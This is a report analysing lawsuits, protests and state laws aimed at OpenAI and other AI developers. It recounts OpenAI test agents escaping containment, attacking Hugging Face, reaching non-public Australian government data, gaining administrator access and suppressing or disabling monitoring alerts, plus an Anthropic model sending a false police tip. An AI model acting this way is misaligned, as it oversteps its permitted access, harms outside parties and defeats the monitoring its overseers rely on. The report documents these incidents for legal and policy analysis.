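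OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and published its results in its system cards and frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how those practices met regulatory requirements, which implies that it did not think a second set of ratings was necessary.

That defence is plausible for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which both frameworks cover. It is weaker for loss of control because, as The Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for that risk. The framework discusses models that undermine safeguards or resist being shut down, but only as subjects for further research, without the High and Critical thresholds it sets elsewhere.

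This accusation is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on the meaning of a sentence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it probably failed to follow its framework. If it did, SB 53 arguably required it to summarise the results when it released the models, at least for the categories that involve catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that a summary doesn't have to mention a tier, or that the GPT-5.6 preview was mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment. Bonta could quickly settle whether OpenAI assigned the tiers by asking for them, but The Midas Project cannot make the company produce them.

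## The states' actions after the Hugging Face incident

Attorneys general can make OpenAI explain how it rated its models, whereas the Midas Project could only ask. Several attorneys general tried to do so after the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI software. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later.

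By mid-November a coalition of states had written to OpenAI, three states had begun their own inquiries, and one of them, California, had sued. Public Citizen had first urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI in January 2024. The suit he filed differs from the one advocates had asked for, and there is no public evidence that they prompted it.

### From a joint letter to subpoenas

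Iowa's attorney general led the states' first joint response, a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed its part in the attack. The states demanded transparency and accountability, arguing that OpenAI had failed to test its technology responsibly and that similar conduct could seriously endanger the public.

Reports differ on how many states took part. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it was joining "a coalition of 15 states". An official count from a participant is more reliable than a news report. The phrase most naturally means 15 states including Pennsylvania, though it could mean 15 others, which would make 16.

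OpenAI did not have to answer the letter. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and Montana's opened an investigation. OpenAI had needed Musk's lawsuit to subpoena its critics, but an attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before suing, to help decide whether to sue. Neither Alabama nor Montana had sued over the attack by 16 November, since Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes California's suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks.

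Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. That month he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

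Sources also disagree on the date of California's subpoena. Mint and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* put it in September, while IBTimes UK put it in October. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that Bonta had served it "yesterday" and had announced his investigation "last month". He announced the investigation in September, so the press release must date from October, and the office last edited the web page on the morning of 1 October. Bonta therefore served the subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day. The FTC also confirmed its own investigation on 30 September.

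### California's two claims

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also allows for up to 100 other defendants whom the state may identify later. California has yet to prove the allegations described below.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Proposition 64's restrictions on private plaintiffs do not apply to the attorney general, so Bonta can sue without finding a customer who lost money.

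Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how it tests its models. The company had assured the public that it tested them under strict control and with constant oversight. According to Bonta, it deliberately left out or removed the safeguards it builds into its released products, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

This is a better deception case than the one CAIDP could make against GPT-4 in 2023, which relied on dangers that OpenAI itself had published. Bonta accepts that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but says it gave a false picture of its precautions.

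Bonta also claims that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The two sides will probably dispute who is responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI has written that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Bonta replies that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. His argument does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having wanted the attack. The Unfair Competition Law generally does not require intent, so it is easier to use here than a criminal law against hacking.

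The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court has to weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and internet users. The state is not claiming that AI research as a whole does more harm than good. OpenAI could answer that a developer has to test whether a model can hack before releasing it, and that this testing carries some risk. Bonta himself has said that such models can be legitimate tools for cyber defence.

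Advocacy groups have trouble suing in federal court over a danger that everyone shares, but a public official needs such a danger to bring a nuisance claim. The official can also ask a judge to address the danger before it causes more harm. But California will have to show that the danger continues, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, so other incidents are very important to the state's case.

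### The evidence

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, the 80 incidents were losses of control reported by OpenAI, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent might escape its controls without attacking anyone, and OpenAI has not published a full list, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 80 were serious.

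The state describes several of the other cases. Agents allegedly got into software repositories and informational websites, and in June 2026 they reached non-public data on Australian government websites. Agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Bonta added two disclosures by OpenAI, reported in AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

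These incidents help Bonta in different ways. The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI and others identified it afterwards, so it is good evidence that the company's monitoring was weak but poor evidence that the company knew an attack was coming. The warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed in late June and early July are better evidence of that knowledge, since the company resumed cyber tests after seeing them. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring is mostly relevant to whether the danger continues.

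Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, so the company will find it hard to deny the basic facts, though it can still dispute what they mean. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the drawback of relying on a company's disclosures is that a developer that publishes less is harder to accuse. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI adopted a policy on 16 September of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Some of the company's disclosures appeared in a lawsuit two months later.

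Bonta also criticises OpenAI for disclosing too little, which may partly offset that incentive. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He refers to more than one subpoena, though his office publicised only the one of 30 September. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

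If Bonta is right about the subpoenas, even an official with legal powers struggled to find out what had happened. The lawsuit gives him stronger powers, because his lawyers can now demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath in the case, and a judge can punish the company if it refuses to cooperate.

### What California wants from the court

Bonta wants an injunction that would stop the alleged violations and make OpenAI test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also seeks to make OpenAI return money or property it gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties.

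The penalties could be very small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court found 80 incidents, counted each as one violation and held both named defendants responsible for all of them, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September.

A court would decide how to count the violations, however, and might not count each incident as one. The total could be far higher, because a single attack can involve hundreds of agents and several victims, and a misleading statement can reach millions of customers. It could also be lower if some of the 80 incidents broke no law.

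Unless the court counts a very large number of violations, surrendering profits would cost OpenAI more than the penalties. But the state would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing. OpenAI has said that the models in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that it had not yet released. The unreleased model had earned nothing from customers. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6, but it could argue that it would have earned the same money after safer tests.

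The injunction matters most for AI safety because it could set requirements for OpenAI's internal testing that the company could not rewrite, and a judge could hold OpenAI in contempt for ignoring them. SB 53, by contrast, lets each developer write its own safeguards, and the October 2025 agreements leave safety decisions to OpenAI's directors and the nonprofit's committee. The injunction's effect would depend on its wording. An order to use "adequate" monitoring would invite the same kind of argument as OpenAI's own framework did, and a judge would struggle to specify anything more technical without expert help.

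No court is known to have ruled on any part of the case. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' report on the newsletter, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, mentions no action by the court.

### Whether California is singling out OpenAI

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

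OpenAI is right that it is not the only company with this problem. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. An Anthropic model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. But an attorney general can usually sue one company without suing others that may have done the same thing, so OpenAI's point is more a complaint about fairness than a legal defence. It also does not rebut the accusations that OpenAI misled the public and obstructed the investigation, which are about OpenAI's own conduct.

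Bonta may still sue other companies. He said in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he takes no action over comparable incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI's objection will look stronger.

He had political reasons to leave the whole industry alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

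### The other states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the chatbot encourages self-harm and violence, collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight and causes addiction, and that OpenAI falsely tells users it is safe. Florida also sued Altman personally. The complaint's ten counts include two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. In October eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. California's case differs because the alleged victims include organisations that OpenAI's agents attacked during testing, whether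 or not they had used its products.

Some of the orders sought in the ChatGPT cases are still closer to what AI safety groups want than California's are. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the eight states want an order against self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. Both requests will be hard to win. Judges normally fit an injunction to the wrong a plaintiff has proved, and harm to teenagers who use a chatbot is a weak basis for controlling research that teenagers aren't exposed to. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

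### The advocates' part in California's suit

In the heading of his complaint, Bonta cites only the Unfair Competition Law and Civil Code section 3494, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. He does not mention SB 53 or charity law in the heading or his introductory summary, and press accounts describe no claim under either. SB 53 could still play a part. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project made a similar accusation, though he does not cite the group in the summary.

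The summary does not mention the October 2025 agreements either. Bonta is suing both the company and the nonprofit, whose safety committee can halt releases under those agreements. This is weak evidence that the suit concerns the agreements, because Florida had also named both organisations in a case about chatbots. Suing the nonprofit also puts Bonta in the odd position of asking a court to take, in penalties, some of the OpenAI charitable assets he supervises.

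EyesOnOpenAI had wanted Bonta to revisit the agreement itself. In May 2026 one of its members, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, said in a statement published by Economic Security Project that the agreement would remain "a potential liability" for OpenAI's investors until Bonta intervened. Her statement concerned the nonprofit's independence and assets, and a victory in the new suit would not necessarily change either.

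Advocates' best-known actions between July and November were not requests for this lawsuit. Public Citizen and others wrote to Congress in July. In early September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode suggested that the Hugging Face incident might have involved a breach of the October 2025 agreements. Bonta announced his investigation at about the same time, but he said his office had already been involved for weeks. Legal Advocates sued OpenAI on 29 September, the day before California's subpoena, but its suit came too late to have prompted the investigation.

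Which states acted first also suggests that the incident mattered more than lobbying. OpenAI's critics had focused on Bonta and Jennings for two years. There is no public sign that they had lobbied the Republican attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama or Montana, yet all three responded. Bonta had heard from advocates many times before 2026, but he chose to negotiate with OpenAI in 2025 and went to court only after its agents had attacked another company.

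Advocates may still have had some influence that outsiders cannot see. Bonta's office invited anyone with information about such incidents to send it in, and an employee or watchdog group could have done so privately. The clearest sign of the safety movement in his summary of the case is a quotation from current and former OpenAI employees, who had warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He quotes them to show that the issue is urgent, but neither of his claims depends on their warning.

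Four nonprofits filed a similar but much more ambitious case in the same court on 12 November, four days before Bonta filed his. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

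They use the same law as Bonta and also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance. Bonta is unlikely to have copied them, because four days is very little time to prepare a 31-page complaint based on a months-long investigation. Florida had also made a public nuisance claim against OpenAI in June. The two cases are probably similar because they concern the same incidents and few other laws were available.

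The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also quote Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that same week that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a belief that AI might one day cause a catastrophe does not show that a company is breaking the law now. The agents' recent attacks are better evidence of a current violation.

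Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property, which they may be able to do. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it spends resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission, not counting what it spends on the lawsuit itself. Public Citizen, which has worked on OpenAI since at least January 2024, might qualify. The companies will probably reply that such groups campaign about AI anyway. If the nonprofits overcome that objection, advocates will have a way to bring their own cases in California without an attorney general's permission, but the nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to stop five companies from developing their most advanced models.

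## Results compared with street protest and legislative campaigns

The four nonprofits that sued in November 2026 want a judge to halt work on the most advanced AI models. Protesters have made similar demands directly to the companies, and other advocates have asked state legislatures for narrower rules. A protester who wants a worldwide ban will nearly always look less successful than a lawyer who wants one clause in a corporate charter, so a fair comparison should measure what advocates obtained against what they asked for. It should also consider whether the result binds the company, how long it took, what resources it required from advocates and what else could explain it.

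### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted the company to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting.

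Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began their own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did; he wanted DeepMind to say it would halt development if the other companies did too. He fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, less than two weeks after Reichstadter began. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Reichstadter lasted 30 days, until his body was "beginning to shut down", and that Amodei never replied.

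A commenter on the forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* predicted that the strike would neither force the company to act nor attract much attention beyond people who already agreed. The strike did not force the company to act, but the prediction about attention was too pessimistic. Trazzi later wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News had covered the protest. He also said that some DeepMind employees had supported it internally, though outsiders can't check that.

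The nearest thing to a concession came at Davos in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered "I think so", according to a Robert Wright newsletter reproduced in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). That is close to what Trazzi had asked for. But Hassabis added that he was already on record as wanting the leading developers to collaborate as AGI approached, so the strike probably didn't change his mind. His answer also committed DeepMind to very little, because its competitors are unlikely to all stop unless governments make them.

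### PauseAI and Google DeepMind's safety commitments

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a moratorium on frontier AI development until developers can ensure that advanced systems are safe. Its much smaller aim in a 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind was to make the company keep a promise. At a 2024 summit, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had helped test them. TIME reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without detailed information on safety tests. Google published a brief model card 22 days later and a 17-page version with specific results on 28 April.

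PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group called this its biggest protest yet and set out what it wanted from Google:

- to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- to publish a timetable for its future safety reports;
- to name the government agencies and independent organisations that test each model, and say when they did so.

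On 29 August the group published an open letter from British parliamentarians with the same demands. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. But it also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, only after releasing the model to the public. It had not disclosed this when a journalist asked earlier. It also named three private testers. These disclosures met part of PauseAI's last demand, but only for one model. TIME's questions may have mattered as much as the signatures, though TIME might not have asked them without the letter.

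Google did better with its next major model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three firms as testers of Gemini 3 and announced a wider partnership with AISI. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI's British branch lists the letter among its achievements and takes some of the credit for AISI's access to Gemini 3 Pro before release.

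The group's claim is plausible, but the letter does not bind Google, and Google had other reasons to improve. It had published its own safety framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025, and it was already working with AISI. California's SB 53 would also soon require it to summarise its risk assessments.

### Stop AI's blockade and the necessity defence

Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025, some members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*. They refused to move, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

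Police had arrested several members at protests since 2024, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. She relied on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. California's standard jury instructions make this defence hard for a protester to establish. The defendant has to prove that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, and reasonably believed that the act was necessary.

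The emergency requirement is an obstacle here, just as the imminent injury requirement is for groups that want to sue. A jury may accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that the danger was pressing on one particular Saturday. Kaufmyn would also have had to persuade the jury that her legal alternatives were inadequate, including the briefs and lobbying that other advocates were pursuing in the same months. It is also hard to see how briefly blocking one door could have prevented a catastrophe.

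Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the risks of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed Encode's brief a year earlier, testified for her, but the jury rejected the defence and convicted her in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

A Stop AI protester was convicted of four misdemeanours, though her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the conviction for interfering with a business because of First Amendment concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

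The trial brought Stop AI more publicity than its ordinary events did. About 20 members attended the press conference that opened the trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to answer the emailed invitation. The verdict received wider coverage, including CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*. Kaufmyn's jail term made news in India, where NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quoted AI researcher David Krueger's suggestion that she might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". But OpenAI made no concessions, and Stop AI's leaders have begun to turn from the companies to San Francisco's City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are the ones who "need to stop those companies".

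This kind of protest continued after her conviction. In August 2026, days before she went to jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### The state AI safety laws

Advocates have won more from state legislatures than from protest, though usually only after legislators weakened the original bill. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which generally means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. Encode and the advocacy arm of Economic Security California sponsored both SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm joined them on SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project joined them on SB 53. Some of the people lobbying for this legislation were also writing to Attorney General Rob Bonta about OpenAI.

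SB 1047 would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Companies objected, and in August 2024 legislators removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that the bill focused on the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

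Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended making developers more transparent. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that recommendation. SB 53 replaced the earlier bill's general duty of care with a duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. A draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

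The sponsors deserve much of the credit for SB 53, because they worked on it from the start and a sponsored bill's text can be traced. They deserve less credit for Newsom's change of mind. The experts he had chosen gave him political cover, Anthropic's endorsement made it harder to argue that no developer could accept the bill, and the concessions made it easier to sign.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes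 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois then went further than either state on audits by passing SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Advocates had twice failed to win that requirement in California. They could try again elsewhere because any state can regulate a company that does business there, whereas only California and Delaware had a strong claim to supervise OpenAI as a charity.

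On 4 September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote the laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said this would not replace government action but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Like Trazzi a year earlier, they were asking the companies to act voluntarily.

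### The results side by side

The table lists the legal cases first, then the protests and the laws. The two groups that wrote to the attorneys general have separate rows because they wanted different things. OpenAI's subpoenas are listed as a burden on advocates because advocates did not ask for them. A dash means there is no result to explain.

| Campaign | Asked for | Obtained | Binding? | Time | Cost to advocates | Strongest rival explanation |
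|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDP's complaint to the FTC | Halt to new GPT releases | Reported inquiry; no known order | No | Under 4 months to the inquiry | Staff time | ChatGPT's sudden prominence |
| Whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC | Enforcement over staff agreements | A senator's letter; some changes by OpenAI | No | 1 month to the letter | Lawyers' time; risk to careers | Press reports of May 2024 |
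| Amicus briefs in Musk's suit | Support for Musk's case against the restructuring | Offer of an early trial | No | 10 weeks to the injunction ruling | Lawyers' time; a subpoena to Encode | Musk's own arguments |
| Public Citizen and the April 2025 petition | Charity's full value paid to independent nonprofits | 26% stake for the existing nonprofit | Yes, as shares it owns | 21 months from first letter | Letters; a subpoena to one petitioner | OpenAI's growth and the states' own advisers |
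| Not For Private Gain's letters | Mission before profit in all decisions | Mission only, for safety and security | Yes; the states can enforce it | 6 months | Legal drafting; subpoenas to some members | The states' own aims |
| The Midas Project's SB 53 accusation | Recognition that OpenAI broke its framework | A denial | No | 9 months so far | Staff time | — |
| California's suit | Safer testing, penalties and profits (the state's request) | No ruling yet | Not yet | 4 months from incident to suit | Almost nothing | The incident itself |
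| Hunger strikes | Halt to AI development, in London only if others halt | Press coverage; a sympathetic answer | No | Up to 30 days | Health | Hassabis's earlier views |
| PauseAI's protest and letter | Prompt safety reports that name testers | Some testers named; a faster report | No | 2 to 5 months | Organising | Google's own policy; SB 53 |
| Stop AI's blockade | Permanent ban | Publicity | No | 21 months so far | Convictions; a week in jail | — |
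| SB 1047 | Duty of care and audits | Veto | No | 7 months | Lobbying | — |
| SB 53 | Enforceable safety duties | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Yes | 9 months, or 20 with SB 1047 | Lobbying; a subpoena to Encode | Newsom's experts; Anthropic's support |
| RAISE Act | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; safety plans | Duties close to SB 53's | From January 2027 | 9 months to signature | Lobbying | California's example |
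| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits | Outside audits | Yes, as a state law | Passed in 2026 | Lobbying | Laws already passed in two states |

All the binding results came from legislatures or from the October 2025 agreements. The laws cover several companies and will outlast any one attorney general, though a legislature can amend them. The agreements cover only OpenAI, but they are stricter in one respect, because they set a standard for its safety decisions that the company can't rewrite.

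The burdens of these tactics are harder to compare. A hunger strike needs almost no money but may permanently damage the striker's health. A letter takes time to write, and a group may then have to pay lawyers because of it, as the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed found. Legislative campaigns need staff who can follow a bill for months, and they face opponents with far more money. A group with one employee can manage a letter or a complaint but would struggle to lobby a legislature alone.

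### Why the restructuring gave advocates more influence

Every legal case involved an official with existing powers, but in the spring of 2025 OpenAI also needed the attorneys general not to oppose a restructuring on which its funding depended. California and Delaware could therefore obtain commitments by withholding their agreement, without first proving that OpenAI had done anything wrong. This may explain why the October 2025 agreements achieved more than the other legal cases.

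The FTC had no comparable leverage over OpenAI in 2023 because the company did not need its permission to release GPT-4. The Midas Project had the same problem in 2026, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex and was not waiting for anything from Bonta.

A written promise seems to help mainly by making an argument easy to check. The attorneys general had OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, while Musk had only emails. PauseAI could point to commitments Google had signed, while Reichstadter appealed to Amodei's conscience.

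Encode's brief and the Not For Private Gain letter can be compared more closely than most of these cases, because they made much the same argument about directors' duties and Tyler Whitmer signed both. The judge ruled without using the argument, while the attorneys general obtained a clause that partly addresses it. Drafting skill can't explain much of the difference. The judge could act only if Musk had a valid claim, but the attorneys general could negotiate about the danger itself.

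That comparison is still imperfect. The states would probably have imposed some conditions anyway, and the judge was considering an emergency request, which is a poor setting for a new theory about corporate duties.

### Research on litigation and policy change

Political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, the best-known sceptic about using courts for social reform, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that court victories change little unless politicians support them. His main example was school segregation, which the US Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later, only about 1 percent of black children in the southern states attended school with white children. By 1972 about 91 percent did, after Congress had banned discrimination in 1964 and made federal school funding depend on compliance.

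These figures are good evidence that the ruling alone did not bring about compliance, but weaker evidence that it was unimportant, because it may have encouraged the movement that persuaded Congress to act. Rosenberg looked for signs of this in press coverage and politicians' statements and found few, but such influence is hard to measure.

The main reply is Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994), a study of the campaign to pay women the same as men for jobs of comparable value. Drawing on more than 100 interviews with activists, McCann found that lawsuits helped recruit workers and put pressure on employers, even though the courts eventually rejected the legal theory. In Washington State, a union won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement worth about $100 million. McCann's method is well suited to studying how campaigns use lawsuits, but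 it can't show how much they would have achieved without suing, and activists may overestimate the value of their own work.

Rosenberg's warning applies only partly to the AI cases. Desegregation required thousands of hostile local officials to change how they ran schools. An order about AI testing would apply to a handful of companies, and a judge could hold any of them in contempt. But the October 2025 agreements do depend on politicians in the way he described, because only the attorneys general can enforce them.

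OpenAI's restructuring fits McCann's account better. No court ruled that the company's plan was unlawful, yet the possibility of a lawsuit by the states helped to change it. But the Washington union had thousands of members whom a lawsuit could mobilise. AI safety groups have few members, so they depend more on an official's willingness to use the threat of a lawsuit.

Lawsuits can also affect a company through its investors. Misato Sato and colleagues examined 108 climate lawsuits against 98 listed companies in Europe and the United States in *Impacts of Climate Litigation on Firm Value* (2024). They compared share prices around each filing or ruling with the prices expected from market movements, and found that a new case or an unfavourable decision reduced a company's value by 0.41 percent on average. For a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in October 2025, that would be about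 $2 billion. The comparison is loose because most of the defendants were energy and other high-emission companies whose shares trade daily. Investors in a fast-growing AI company might hardly react to a similar case, or might react much more strongly if it threatened to stop the company from training models.

### Research on protest

Researchers who study protest have to separate its effects from those of public opinion, since people are more likely to protest where many others already agree with them. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues did this in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) by comparing places where it rained during the Tea Party rallies, conservative protests held across the United States on 15 April 2009, with otherwise similar places where it didn't. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger,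 Republicans won more votes in 2010 and members of Congress voted more conservatively.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6 to 2.5 percent higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. He also found that nonviolent protests affected news coverage most when the authorities or vigilantes responded with force.

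These studies support the claim that protest can change policy by influencing voters and elected politicians. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, whereas Stop AI gathered about 20 people for Kaufmyn's trial. Voters also cannot remove Amodei or Hassabis from their jobs. PauseAI's letter fits the research better than the hunger strikes do because politicians signed it, and several of them later spoke in a parliamentary debate that the group had helped to organise.

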